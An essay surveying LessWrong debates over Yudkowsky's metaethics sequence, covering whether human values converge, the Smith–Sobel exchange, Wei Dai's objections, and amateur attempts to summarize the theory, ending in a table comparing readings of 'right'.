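Luke Muehlhauser was still confused by the sequence in 2013 and explained why in a comment on ChrisHallquist's post. He thought Yudkowsky had successfully argued that something like moral realism is possible in a purely physical universe. But Yudkowsky also seemed to think it is actually true, and Muehlhauser couldn't find an argument for that. One way it could be true is if people's values would converge strongly once they had better information and enough time to work out the contradictions in what they want. Muehlhauser thought this claim "hasn't really been argued", so he didn't know why Yudkowsky found it plausible.

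On Yudkowsky's theory, moral statements could be true or false even if people's values never converged. But people who disagreed about morality might then not be disagreeing about the same thing, and the theory would look much less like moral realism.

ChrisHallquist asked whether Muehlhauser meant convergence among all agents or only among psychologically normal humans. He thought Yudkowsky would reject the wider claim, because of *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, but accept the narrower one. He cited Yudkowsky's post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) as the argument for the narrower claim. He also remembered a post, which sounds like *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, that warned against hastily blaming moral disagreements on fundamentally different values. Muehlhauser granted that psychological unity was "sort of an argument" for convergence among humans, but called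 it "more like a hand-wave".

### Why people share complex adaptations

Yudkowsky's argument is about how natural selection builds complex adaptations, such as eyes and wings, that need many genes working together. Suppose gene B is useful only to animals that also have gene A. While A is rare, B seldom helps its carriers, so selection does little to spread it. Once nearly every member of the species has A, B helps nearly all its carriers and can spread too. Gene C, which needs both A and B, can then follow. By the time an adaptation has become complex, the whole species has most of the genes for it.

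Sexual reproduction also makes it hard for a complex adaptation to persist in only part of a population, because it reshuffles the genes in every generation. Yudkowsky imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each of which occurs independently in ten percent of the population. The chance that one individual has all six is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001,

or one in a million. Even that individual would pass on only about half of the set to each child.

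John Tooby and Leda Cosmides had already given an academic version of the argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They argued that human nature can be universal even though every person is genetically unique, because people differ in many genes but share complex psychological adaptations.

Yudkowsky allows for small differences between people, just as one bird may have smoother feathers than another though both have wings. He also makes an exception for men and women, since natural selection can favor different traits in the two sexes. Otherwise he expects human brains to have the same design, and he offers some evidence for this. People in every known culture feel joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise, and show them with the same facial expressions. Anthropologists would hardly bother to report that a newly discovered tribe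 told stories, made promises and got jealous, because they would expect this of any tribe.

Some commenters thought Yudkowsky had overstated the biology. One pointed out that a gene B that helps only alongside gene A can spread even if just 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it. Selection for B is then a fifth as strong, but that may be enough. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's claim that complex adaptations are "necessarily" universal. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that humans are biologically alike, since people plainly do have the same organs and the same basic emotions.

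### From shared brains to shared values

One reader, Z. M. Davis, guessed that the post was groundwork for a later argument that humans have a more or less objective morality. Davis doubted that such an argument would work, because people vary enormously by human standards, and because it is odd to tell someone that her moral views are contrary to human nature when she couldn't hold them if they were. Someone, evidently Yudkowsky, replied, "that's not what this is a dependency for." The post itself warns readers not to expect artificial minds to resemble human ones. According to a wiki summary that readers used when rereading the post in 2012, people naively expect all other minds to work like theirs.

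But a month later, in *The Meaning of Right*, Yudkowsky did use the post for something like Davis's purpose, giving the psychological unity of humankind as a reason to hope that people's moralities overlap. He also mentioned that people argue about morality by appealing to symmetry, simplicity and rules that apply to everyone. So ChrisHallquist was right about why Yudkowsky was optimistic, but Yudkowsky never developed that reason into an argument that values converge.

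People with the same brain design could still have different values for several reasons. One is that they can have the same emotions in different strengths. A later commenter on the post gave the example of pity. Nearly everyone can feel it, but some people feel a great deal, others feel very little, and psychopaths may feel none. Suppose two mothers both love their children and care about fairness, and each has the chance to jump the queue for a good school. One takes it and the other doesn't, because they weigh the two values differently. Further reflection might lead them to agree, but the argument about genes doesn't imply that it would.

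Sharing a desire can also put people in conflict. Another commenter observed that if everyone selfishly promotes their own ends, there may be few outcomes that everybody wants. For example, parents everywhere want their own children to do well, so they compete with each other.

Moral views also come partly from culture. Yudkowsky apparently told another commenter that his principle "does not hold for human artifacts and human memes", because people can change many parts of an invention or an idea at once, which evolution cannot do. A moral code is partly a human invention, and the argument puts no limit on how much such inventions can differ. One would need another reason to think that reflection removes the differences caused by upbringing.

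People may even differ in how they reflect. In 2010 Roko suggested that people with Asperger's syndrome are more attracted to moral theories that judge acts only by their consequences, and that this counted against Yudkowsky's expectation of convergence. Jack thought they were attracted to consistent systems of any kind and willing to ignore intuitions that conflict with them. Neither had much evidence. But some people give up an intuition to save a principle while others give up the principle, and two people who differ in this way could hear the same arguments and end up further apart.

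The argument does show that human Pebblesorters are very unlikely. Most people can see why someone would care about loyalty or mercy, even if they would care less in the same situation. That supports Yudkowsky's advice to keep arguing with other people instead of treating them as aliens, but it doesn't show that those arguments would end in agreement.

Ishaan thought the question was empirical. In Ishaan's account, Yudkowsky assumed that if people from a culture that practiced torture and human sacrifice had our wealth and knowledge, their morality would slowly become more like ours, even without outside pressure, while ours would not become more like theirs. Ishaan didn't expect every difference to disappear, and mentioned ordinary people who want revenge or care strongly about purity. Ishaan guessed that human values cluster around a single peak without fully converging.

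### What the philosophers were arguing about

Muehlhauser responded to the unargued assumption with little argument of his own. He listed nine works, dated 1999 to 2012, that he said "argue for pessimism about value convergence". On the other side, he knew of only one philosophical work, Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994), though he said there were probably others.

The earliest work on the list is the philosopher David Sobel's reply to Smith. Smith claimed that we can have some confidence that all fully rational agents would converge in their desires. In his sense, a fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and reasons correctly. Sobel (1999) argues in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that Smith has given no good reason to expect this convergence.

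Sobel first separates two meanings of convergence. If you and I both want you to have the larger slice of cake, we want the same outcome. If each of us wants the larger slice for himself, we have the same kind of desire but want different outcomes. Smith meant the second sort of convergence. A shared brain design also makes that sort more likely, but people who converge in this way can still fight over the cake.

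Matters of taste are an obvious difficulty for Smith, since no amount of information will make everyone prefer chocolate ice cream to vanilla. Smith's solution was to treat a person's tastes as part of their circumstances, so that everyone could agree that people who like beer have a reason to order beer. Sobel thinks this is clever but doesn't cover what the philosopher Allan Gibbard calls ideals. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be. Yudkowsky's example of almonds and killing similarly separates personal preference from morality. Sobel points out that people disagree about which preferences are ideals. Some people would want to dress fashionably even if they stopped caring about fashion, while others regard clothes as a matter of taste. For full convergence, everyone would have to agree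 about which of their preferences are ideals and have the same ideals.

Smith's main evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement, and that people have settled disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's. Sobel replies that people have often agreed for bad reasons: the arguments contained mistakes, the speaker was persuasive for reasons unrelated to the argument, or the listeners were in no position to object. Often both sides already shared a moral education and vocabulary. Smith would need historical cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and good reasoning. Smith had also endorsed the suggestion that religion held back moral thinking. Sobel notes that this makes past agreement even weaker evidence, since so much of it rested on religious authority.

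Ishaan objected that some of the works on Muehlhauser's list were about rational agents in general and only a subset were about human beings. Sobel's paper supports this objection. He says that Smith needs convergence among all possible agents, not just among actual humans, "as if we could make ourselves right by killing dissenters". Yudkowsky agrees that possible agents wouldn't converge, so much of the paper applies only to Smith. But Sobel's point about history applies to both. Anyone who cites the decline of slavery or human sacrifice as evidence that human values converge has to show that argument and knowledge caused the decline, not conquest or imitation.

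Smith (2024) gives up his argument in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, where he says he failed to show that rational agents converge. He explains the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon. Shinger is a utilitarian, who judges acts by how much good they do overall. Shcanlon is a contractualist, who judges them by principles that people could justify to one another. Both reason very well. Each considers the other's premises carefully, finds satisfactory grounds for rejecting them, and brings their own beliefs and desires into harmony. Smith can't say that the ideal reasoner is whichever one starts from true moral premises, because he wanted to use the agreement of ideal reasoners to establish that there are moral truths at all.

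Yudkowsky accepts similar circular reasoning when he uses people's existing values to distinguish corrections to those values from damage to them. This doesn't undermine his project, because he isn't trying to prove from a neutral starting point that there are moral facts. But if Shinger and Shcanlon were real, each could use their own values to justify their own conclusions, and Yudkowsky's method would give them no way to tell which of them, if either, was wrong.

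Smith also explains why agreement among actual people wouldn't have satisfied him. Even if everyone alive wanted only to maximize pleasure in the world, everyone in another possible world might want something else. He thinks the moral facts would then be different there, which would be relativism. Yudkowsky can resist that step because he treats "right" as rigid. That reply probably wouldn't satisfy Smith, who wants moral facts to give every reflective agent a reason to act. Smith now tries to derive such reasons from what it is to be an agent, without relying on people's moral opinions. If he succeeds, even an intelligent paperclip maximizer would have moral obligations that it had reason to fulfill, and Yudkowsky would have been wrong about that as well as about human convergence.

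### Whose computation is it?

If everyone's values converged, it would hardly matter whether "right" referred to the speaker's standard or humanity's, because the two would be the same. This may be why Yudkowsky never had to choose between them. Buybuydandavis complained that he "finesses the point by talking about an abstract algorithm" without specifying whether the algorithm contains my values, your values or some mixture of different people's values. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky had left this vague deliberately, because it would have been so easy to clear up. The commenter also found it peculiar that people kept debating what Yudkowsky had concluded while he was somewhere around the site.

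His defenders could be equally vague about whose values they meant. One commenter said that moral reasoning should find actions that *we* want beforehand, value at the time and approve of afterward. TheAncientGeek asked who "we" were. If I would benefit from killing you, I might approve of it before, during and after, but you and I together would not.

Suppose the values of two people, Ruth and Tom, really do differ. A murderer is now old and harmless, punishing him would deter nobody, and everyone who loved his victim is dead. Ruth thinks he deserves to suffer, while Tom thinks it is simply bad for someone to suffer when it does no good. Both still hold these views after learning all the facts and hearing all the arguments.

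If "right" refers to the speaker's own extrapolated values, Ruth is correct when she says "It is right to punish him", and so is Tom when he says "It isn't." They want different things, but they aren't contradicting each other. Chappell found this result unacceptable, and Yudkowsky was willing to accept it.

If "right" refers to humanity's extrapolated values, Ruth and Tom do contradict each other, and who is right depends on everyone else's values. If the majority settles the matter and most people would end up agreeing with Tom, Ruth is wrong, even though she knows all the facts and has reasoned correctly. If only unanimous values count, there is no answer, because Ruth and Tom are both human and they disagree. So this reading needs a rule for combining people's values, and *The Meaning of Right* doesn't contain one.

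The standard might instead be that of a psychologically typical human. ChrisHallquist had this in mind when he quoted Yudkowsky's phrase "neurologically intact humans". If people as vengeful as Ruth are very unusual, she is wrong, much as a color-blind person can be wrong about whether two socks match. But a desire for retribution is common, and if Ruth and Tom are both typical, this reading doesn't settle their dispute either.

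Psychopaths are one reason somebody might still define morality by the values of the typical human rather than those of all humanity. Moss_Piglet put them at about one percent of the population and asked what would happen to them when someone extrapolated human values. In a majority vote they would make little difference. If everyone had to agree, a single psychopath could keep torture from counting as wrong. Referring to typical humans avoids this, but somebody has to decide who is typical. Moss_Piglet objected that psychopathy may be a successful evolutionary strategy rather than damage to a normal brain, in which case calling psychopaths defective already favors other people's values over theirs.

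Yudkowsky's comments in 2010 fit the first reading best. He said that people may occasionally mean different things by "right", but that it is drastic to assume so. If the word referred to humanity's standard by definition, people who used it in the ordinary way would all mean the same thing, however unusual their values. But his warning against assuming a difference is advice about how to treat an opponent, and it doesn't give Muehlhauser any evidence that most disputes would end in agreement.

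### Wei Dai's objection

Muehlhauser worried about differences between people. In 2011, Wei Dai, whose post on complex values had started the 2010 argument, raised a problem that could occur even with only one person.

Suppose Ruth is undecided about the murderer. If she reads about the causes of violent behavior before she reads the victim's letters, she ends up firmly against retribution. If she reads the letters first, she ends up firmly in favor of it. She sees everything in both cases, so there may be no single view she would hold after hearing all the arguments. Yudkowsky had conceded in 2008 that the order of the arguments might matter in this way.

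Wei Dai took Yudkowsky to identify "right" with the ideal morality Yudkowsky would have if he heard all the arguments, to whatever extent that was coherent. Wei Dai argued that if a typical human's morality turned out to be incoherent when extrapolated, "right" would refer to nothing under Yudkowsky's theory. He thought the word should still mean something in that case, so he concluded that the theory must be wrong.

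Wei Dai had no better theory, but held that the correct answer must be at least as good as "my current (unextrapolated) preferences". Someone who can't discover what they would want after infinite reflection still has reasons to feed their children this evening. Wei Dai concluded that "nothing" can't be the correct answer, because it is a worse answer than current preferences.

One reader asked how Wei Dai could reach such a strong conclusion from informal writing, when Yudkowsky might have meant something else or not made the idea precise. Wei Dai agreed that the general approach might survive with a better understanding of "extrapolation" and "coherence", and rejected only the theory as it then appeared.

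Another participant in the discussion doubted that a person could be unable to know what they care about. They argued that the human mind is a computer of finite complexity, so if you gave it a complete description of itself, it could work out the answer, apart from some difficult mathematics. They asked how a human differs from a paperclip maximizer in this respect. One difference is that the designers of a paperclip maximizer could have written its goal down in one place, whereas people have habits, feelings and principles that conflict. From a complete description of Ruth, you could predict what she would say after reading the letters or after reading the book, but you couldn't work out which she should read first.

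The phrase "to whatever extent" gives Yudkowsky a partial answer. Ruth's views on retribution may depend on what she reads first, while she concludes in any case that it is wrong to torture a child for fun. "Right" would then have a definite meaning only in some cases, as "bald" does. It would refer to nothing only if her conclusions depended on her reading order in every case. Wei Dai's objection is therefore strongest if human values are thoroughly incoherent, and nobody in the exchange showed that they are. But the theory is most likely to have no answer in the hard cases, which people argue about most.

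Wei Dai returned to the subject in a short post of December 2012, *Morality Isn't Logical*, after Yudkowsky had described moral facts as partly logical. Wei Dai argued that once mathematicians have checked a proof in a consistent system, they needn't worry that someone will find an equally good proof of the opposite, whereas a new moral argument can always reverse the conclusion of an earlier one. For all we know, Wei Dai suggested, a person who reasons about fairness is just wandering at random from one view to the next. The person's brain does run an algorithm that one can study logically, but that doesn't make morality logical, since the same is true of literary criticism.

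This is a serious problem for the comparison with the Pebblesorters. Their war over heaps of 1957 could end for good because no later argument can make 1957 prime. Yudkowsky could reply that a question may have a definite answer even if people have only unreliable ways of finding it. A heap of 1957 pebbles was composite before anyone could prove much about primes. But we know that questions about primes have definite answers, and Wei Dai was asking how we know that questions about fairness do too.

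In 2014 Wei Dai listed six metaethical positions that all seemed plausible. On one of them, there are no moral facts to discover, but each person who reflects on their values arrives at one stable set, which they can reasonably call their own. On another, the values a person arrives at depend on trivial things, such as whether they had a cup of coffee before they started reflecting. Yudkowsky's theory works reasonably well if the first position is true and badly if the second is. Wei Dai didn't claim to know which of the six was true.

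### Had Yudkowsky solved it?

By then the dispute was also about how confident anyone should be. Muehlhauser had written in 2011 that he wanted to solve the philosophical problems of safe AI, prominently metaethics, in 15 years rather than 20. Yudkowsky replied that Muehlhauser was setting out to resolve confusions "that, um, I kinda already resolved". He granted that the sequence had partly failed, but he saw this as a failure to communicate the solution. He thought that answering a question such as what morality is made of mostly means clearing up a confusion, which may take one person decades and another a few seconds.

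Wei Dai criticized this attitude in comments written in 2025 and 2026. Wei Dai said that many people who work on AI alignment think they already have a solution to metaethics, and that Yudkowsky explicitly claimed to have one in the sequence. Wei Dai wanted to talk them out of this belief, and thought Yudkowsky had been "too confident in his own metaethics" and, to a lesser degree, in his decision theory. Wei Dai also thought it was a bad plan for anyone to solve such problems on a deadline and build the answers into an AI, especially while most professional philosophers believed the answers were wrong.

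Neither comment mentions an answer from Yudkowsky, but other readers responded. One asked whether a person might reason correctly to a conclusion that most philosophers reject. Yudkowsky had often told his readers to be comfortable disagreeing with the majority, as atheists are, and someone might think that academic philosophy rewards the wrong things. The same reader added that it is easier to be sure other people are wrong than to be sure of one's own alternative. That applies to Yudkowsky, who could be right that no argument compels every mind and that "good" doesn't mean "whatever people want", but still be wrong that human values are coherent enough to give the word a definite meaning.

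Another reader, who didn't believe in objective moral facts, shared Wei Dai's practical worry. This reader feared that people who used obedient AIs to help them reflect on their values would often reflect badly and reach outcomes they would now consider terrible. So one can reject moral realism and still think extrapolation might go wrong. Wei Dai accepted this, but still worried that people who had settled on the wrong metaethics would make such outcomes more likely.

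Yudkowsky could reply that if an AI followed people's extrapolated volition, people who knew more might also correct his mistakes about metaethics. This defense covers errors in his list of goods, such as leaving out friendship, but it works less well against Wei Dai's objection. If people's conclusions depend on the order in which they hear arguments, the AI still has to present them in some order, so its designer will have influenced the result before anyone starts to reflect.

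## Newcomers' questions and attempts at a plain explanation

In *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, Yudkowsky wrote that humans and Pebblesorters could agree on all the facts about their two standards. Both species could accept that sorting pebbles into prime heaps is arbitrary and unjustified, but not p-arbitrary or p-unjustified. He put a prefix only on the Pebblesorters' words. Readers who were going through the old posts one at a time reached this one in 2012 and added a prefix for the human standard too, calling it "h-morality" and the Pebblesorters' standard "p-morality".

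One of them, probably Shmi, asked why Yudkowsky thought p-morality was inferior, "not just h-inferior". Oscar_Cunningham replied that Yudkowsky didn't think so, since he didn't believe in a universal "inferior" for comparing the two. TheOtherDave found this very unlikely. He expected Yudkowsky to say that p-morality simply is inferior, and to reject the term "h-inferior" if it implied that "h-morality is p-inferior" was an equally good judgment.

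A third reader, fubarobfusco, pointed out that "inferior" is a human word and already means what the others were writing as "h-inferior", so adding the prefix was like saying "h-Boston". All three then found that they agreed. Oscar_Cunningham had used "inferior" for a judgment made from no particular standpoint, which Yudkowsky doesn't think exists, while TheOtherDave had used it as Yudkowsky does. But the original question had ruled out "h-inferior" as an answer, and Yudkowsky recognized no other kind of inferiority.

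Another reader argued that morality is a "Good Move" because well-being and cooperation help people to achieve more of both, whereas prime heaps don't help their builders to make more prime heaps. Others objected that a paperclip maximizer would value cooperation only as a way to get more paperclips. The reader later added a note saying that this argument was not the point of Yudkowsky's post.

Another commenter introduced the term "o-morality" for an objective standard, if one exists, and said nobody had shown that torturing someone is o-worse than scattering pebbles. The commenter was so afraid of what o-morality might require that they preferred to stay h-right and never find out. The prefixes made it easy to see that Pebblesorters would make the same choice for p-right reasons.

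### Short answers to newcomers

In question-and-answer threads from around 2012 and 2013, readers asked for a short explanation of the theory. One commenter thought the sequence was badly incomplete, with too little on how to combine people's preferences. Another said the problem was much worse: "Nobody on LW seems to be able to understand it at all." The reply was "Nah. Subjectivism. Euthyphro."

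In Plato's *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. A subjectivist gives the second kind of answer about morality, that acts are right because people care about them. Yudkowsky denies that saving a child is right because people care about it, so anyone who took the three-word reply as a summary would have mistaken his position for the one he was trying to avoid.

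A more sympathetic reader also found the point simple. On this reader's account, "right" is a very complex set of preferences that exists only implicitly in human brains, so one can do the right thing without first justifying it to "an ideal philosophy student of perfect emptyness". A skeptic objected that in real life it is rather arbitrary what counts as a preference and what counts as a bias. For example, many people would give more to rescue one child whose photograph they have seen than to rescue ten they haven't. The sympathetic reader claimed to have a quantitative way to draw the line. Asked how much weight each value should get, the reader said that built-in algorithms determined that.

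Another newcomer had read the sequence twice and understood it to say that humans evolved a morality, that humans are all we have, and that this morality therefore deserves to control the entire future. They thought this sounded silly and asked for a summary. Somebody explained that joy and beauty are good, that "good" has no content beyond goals like these, and that evolution explains why we care about them but isn't one of our reasons for caring. One reader replied that this "definitely sounds like standard moral relativism", with the caveat that we naturally endorse our own version, and called it *appraiser relativism*, the view that the truth of a moral judgement depends on the standards of the person making it.

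On that view, a Babyeater who says eating babies is right is telling the truth, because the Babyeater is the one judging. Yudkowsky would say that the Babyeater's sentence isn't about what is right. The explanation hadn't mentioned this, so the reader couldn't have known that Yudkowsky had a reason for rejecting the label.

The explainer had also said that the standard contains no representation of itself, and that this was an advantage. The newcomer suspected that "the password" here was Löb's theorem, but admitted that they only almost understood why. On LessWrong, a password is an answer a student gives because the teacher will accept it. The explainer's account was stricter than Yudkowsky's, since Yudkowsky saw nothing wrong with a person endorsing their own standard. The explainer then conceded that caring about goodness might be good by this standard.

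The clearest explanation in these threads compared "good" to "green". Something is green, roughly, if it gives off much more light between 520 and 570 nanometers than in the rest of the visible range. Things can be green even where there are no people, so one can ask whether tyrannosaurs were green. People have a word for this property because of the cells in their eyes, but that doesn't make greenness relative. If they saw in the ultraviolet, they might instead have a word "breen" for things that give off light mostly between 260 and 285 nanometers. In the same way, "good" is about things like happiness and freedom, and if people had evolved to care about prime heaps, they might have had the word "pood".

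The comparison separates what a word means from why people have it, without mentioning rigid designators. But it relies on speakers agreeing about which things are green. Another commenter said they consistently used "blonde" for different people than almost everyone else did. Whether someone is blonde is a fact in the commenter's sense of the word and also in everyone else's, but the two senses differ. The commenter thought "good" worked the same way, and concluded that Yudkowsky was a relativist who disliked how relativists talk.

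The answer came from an old comment that Yudkowsky had agreed with, written by a reader named steven under *Abstracted Idealized Dynamics*. Suppose Ann judges that Ben should apologize. According to steven, she is judging that an apology solves a certain problem, and the machinery she and Ben *share* for judging what is desirable determines which problem. Learning more will bring them both closer to the solution, but the fact that they would want it doesn't make it the solution.

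This account differs from Chappell's, in which the speaker's desires fix what "right" refers to. It explains how Ann can contradict Ben, but it fits what Yudkowsky says about the Babyeaters less well. He says that they should stop eating their young, and on this account Ann can't say so, because they share too little of our machinery.

The commenter with the unusual idea of "blonde" doubted that even humans share enough. Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson appeared to disagree about the *repugnant conclusion*, the claim that a vast population with lives barely worth living could be better than a smaller, very happy one. If no amount of information would resolve their disagreement, then by steven's definition they couldn't make "should" statements to each other about it. A defender replied that people all over the world use baby talk and still go to see *Macbeth*. The commenter also disagreed with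 many friends about anger. The commenter thought it blameworthy to get angry, the friends thought it blameworthy not to get angry at an outrage, and neither side seemed to have a deeper premise to argue from.

### Elves and eggnog

On 12 October 2016, the LessWrong user Bound_up posted a link to an essay titled *An attempt in layman's language to explain the metaethics sequence in a single post*. The link post has 2 points and 93 comments on the page listing that month's posts at LessWrong (2016).

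Bound_up's explanation used elves in place of the Pebblesorters. The elves care about "The Christmas Spirit", which has to do with eggnog, and can't imagine why anyone would send food to millions of starving children. They don't claim to be moral and aren't trying to be. Bound_up concluded that the elves care about something other than morality, rather than having a morality of their own. Bound_up described morality itself as "Frozen, if you will." On this view, if people came to approve of slavery, they would have stopped caring about what is moral, and slavery would still not be moral.

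That much is faithful to Yudkowsky, and easier to follow than *The Meaning of Right*. Bound_up then explained human disagreement by claiming that everybody is born with the same "Morality Equation" in their brain. In this account, people go wrong because they don't use the equation, use it badly or don't want to act on it. Nobody can write it down or say how much each part should count, but every moral dispute between humans has a definite answer. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had only hoped that people's standards would overlap.

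One critic thought the elves made the argument too easy by conceding that the Christmas Spirit isn't morality, and proposed dwarves instead. Any dwarf who strikes a rich seam of ore must call out so that the others can take a share, and the dwarves criticize and shun anyone who keeps quiet. They regard the rule as an obligation and have never conceded that it isn't morality. The critic asked why it isn't a moral system.

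Bound_up could answer that sharing a lucky find is fair, so the dwarves care about at least part of morality. But that answer works only if their rule resembles one of ours. The critic asked about what the dwarves do with their rule, such as praising, blaming and shunning, and they could do all of these with a rule no human would endorse.

### V(species, individual)

MrMind tried to restate the theory in symbols and asked Bound_up whether the summary was accurate. V is a function that takes a species and an individual and returns the values that move them. An underscore marks the place where the individual would go:

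V(Elves, _) = Christmas spirit

V(Pebblesorters, _) = primality

V(Humans, _) = morality

If V(Humans, Alice) differs from V(Humans, _), MrMind wrote, that doesn't make morality subjective. It indicates that Alice is behaving immorally.

With the individual left out, however, V(Humans, _) is a rule that gives one set of values for Alice and perhaps another for Bob, and MrMind didn't say how to get from these to a single standard. If the standard is whatever most people value at the time, then an early opponent of slavery was behaving immorally. To avoid this, V would have to return values that people have already corrected by learning and reflection. Even then, a difference between Alice's values and the standard would show only that she *cares* about the wrong things. She might not care about honesty and still never lie, because she is afraid of being caught.

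Bound_up agreed with the summary except for MrMind's description of morality as a computation that doesn't exist independently of the agents who carry it out. Bound_up replied that a moral act would be moral even if no being cared, just as a prime number would still be prime, and that evolution explains only why there are creatures who care.

In this notation, morality and the Christmas Spirit are also two outputs of one function. The critic asked whether every action is then both moral and immoral, depending on which species one puts in. Bound_up thought they had "ceased to argue about anything but definitions", and coined "spiritould" to keep the two subjects apart. In Bound_up's terms, everything that exists *should* do what the morality equation favors and *spiritould* do what the Christmas Spirit favors, but humans are moved by the first fact and elves by the second.

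The critic answered that being moved to do something is different from being obligated to do it. A thief may want to steal without being obligated to, and a debtor may not want to pay what he owes. If many different equations obligate everybody, the same act is both required and forbidden. If only the human equation does, somebody has to explain why, and it isn't enough to say that it moves us.

Bound_up can answer the first half of this objection. The elves' equation doesn't obligate anyone, because "spiritould" is not a kind of "should", so an act can be both forbidden and very festive without contradiction. The second half is harder to answer. Another commenter argued that it is more useful to keep the word "morality" for the values that can move us. By that rule, the critic said, my car is a car because it takes me places, and yours isn't one. The critic thought that aliens might be "differently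 moral", just as other people have different mothers rather than no mothers.

Bound_up eventually told the critic, "you have my word that you have not understood the idea." The critic had been finding holes in the theory and saw no reason to attribute them to misunderstanding. Yudkowsky and komponisto had reached the same impasse in 2010.

One commenter in the thread disagreed with Yudkowsky about more than terminology. The commenter believed that what is good for a creature depends on its nature, so if it is in the Babyeaters' nature to eat their young, it is right for them to do so and humans should leave them alone. Bound_up asked whether the commenter would help catch the children as they pleaded. The commenter said yes, given the story's assumptions, because the children who survived would grow up to think that it would have been right to eat them. Bound_up asked why the adult's opinion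 should count for more than the child's. The commenter answered that the adult had changed its mind in the normal course of growing up, as human adults do. The commenter doubted that such a species could evolve, but if it did, whether the children lived would depend on whether humans acted on this view or Yudkowsky's.

### The Romans

A different objection was that Bound_up's summary was "both unsupported and unfalsifiable". Bound_up had suggested that Roman soldiers accepted slavery because they didn't understand how much slaves suffer. The objector called this preposterous because Romans could be enslaved, and many had been slaves or had enslaved ancestors. They still didn't think slavery immoral, whereas white Americans in no danger of being enslaved campaigned to abolish it.

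Bound_up replied that a Roman might also have needed to realize that people are equal. The objector answered that this is the moral belief in dispute, not a fact that could lead someone to it. Bound_up then tried to derive it. You think the people you love have value, and that they would still have it if you forgot them. If value doesn't depend on your knowing someone, strangers may have it too. Bound_up thought that people are born with concern for a few others and a wish to be consistent, and that together these lead to concern for everyone.

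The objector pointed out that a Roman could reject the first step by holding that people have value only *to* someone. He would value his own family, expect strangers to value theirs, and be consistent. Another commenter argued similarly that a person can object to going to jail without objecting to jails.

Bound_up admitted to having given no evidence, but regarded the theory as more of a definition than a derivation, and a definition, like that of a triangle, can't be disproved. This is a reasonable defense of the claim that "right" names a fixed standard. But it can't support the claims that all humans are born with that standard, or that the Romans would have given up slavery if they had known what we know, because those are claims about people, and evidence could count against them.

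One commenter was "getting really sick" of hearing that Yudkowsky expected all humans to agree, and quoted his paper on coherent extrapolated volition. In it, Yudkowsky allows that people's wishes may diverge, and suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. The commenter read the sequence as saying that perhaps 95% of people's extrapolated values would fall into one cluster. Bound_up agreed, said the mistake came from simplifying for brevity, and now said that people are born with "ABOUT the same" equation.

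### Was the prose at fault?

ChrisHallquist asked in 2013 why people didn't understand the sequence, and some readers blamed the writing. One had struggled through *The Meaning of Right* alone and estimated its length at more than 7,000 words. This reader complained of "an extraordinarily high ratio of filler to content" and agreed with Hanson's request for a summary in a few lines.

Defenders replied that the critic had skipped the prerequisites. Yudkowsky had warned readers about starting with that post, and had blamed inferential distance for their trouble. One defender argued that Yudkowsky wrote a whole sequence because unprepared people immediately misunderstand him, deciding, for instance, that he thinks morality is about humans because humans are best. But the same defender admitted that "even half the people who do read the sequence" come away thinking it is moral relativism or something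 similar. If so, missing preparation explains only some of the confusion.

Another defender said that most people on LessWrong had read all of Yudkowsky's Sequences, the larger collection that includes the posts on metaethics. The defender withdrew the claim after somebody cited the site's 2011 survey, in which 253 people, or 23.2%, said they had read almost all of the Sequences.

The argument resumed years later, under a post that told writers on AI safety to be clearer. One reader accused a critic of responding to a ChatGPT summary of the sequence, and quoted *Metaethics*, a short LessWrong entry last edited in 2021, as a better guide. According to the entry, Yudkowsky is loosely a cognitivist but not a moral realist, and so denies that moral sentences refer to facts about the world. This is a poor summary, because he held that part of what makes rescuing a child right is whether the child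 is off the train tracks. The entry is better in its description of moral thinking as being about a logical subject, which different people's standards may largely share but which wouldn't motivate every possible mind.

This defender of the sequence granted that nobody knows how to specify human values, and said that this was the problem Yudkowsky had pointed out. The critic replied that nobody knows whether those values form a coherent whole either, and that Yudkowsky's theory therefore amounted to "ethics is X", where X is undefined and may not exist. The defender denied that Yudkowsky says this and didn't think the summary advanced the conversation. Clearer writing would not have settled this dispute, because Yudkowsky might still have been unable to say what X contains.

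The defender tested the complaint about clarity by reading two posts from the sequence, one with 130 votes and one with 21, and found both "clear and readable". The critic thought a better test was whether sympathetic readers could summarize the argument, which they seemed to find extremely hard. The defender accepted this difficulty as evidence that the sequence was unclear. A reader can easily follow each post and still finish the sequence without knowing whether "right" refers to their own standard or to one that all humans share.

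## Five questions that separate a misreading from a disagreement

Somebody who objects to Yudkowsky's theory may have misunderstood it, or may have understood it and found it wrong. It is often hard to tell which until one asks what the objector thinks the theory implies in particular cases. Five questions are enough to distinguish the main readings:

- If a pill made everyone value murder, would murder become right?
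- Do we and the Babyeaters disagree about morality?
- Could a person's fully informed values still be mistaken?
- Do any two humans mean the same thing by "right"?
- Does knowing what is right move every mind?

Yudkowsky thinks people can know the facts and still go wrong because they have missed a good argument, so "fully informed" here means more than knowing the facts. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry on an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed many articles, lists three ways to improve a person's judgment: knowing more, considering more arguments, and having more self-knowledge and perhaps self-control. In the table below, a fully informed person has done all three.

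In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky says that people disagree only if they are talking about the same thing and it is possible to be wrong about it. Two tourists arguing about the height of a tower disagree if they are looking at the same tower, but not if they are looking at different ones. Similarly, two people "mean the same thing" here if their word "right" refers to the same standard.

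The last row gives the answers that Yudkowsky's own words support, with "Open" where he didn't settle the question.

| What "right" means | Would the pill make murder right? | Do we and the Babyeaters disagree about morality? | Could fully informed values be mistaken? | Do any two humans mean the same thing? | Does knowing what is right move every mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever the speaker values | Yes | No, each side describes its own values | Not the speaker's own | Only if their values match | No |
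| Whatever the speaker's species values | Yes | No, each side describes its own values | An unusual individual's could, but not the whole species' | Yes | No |
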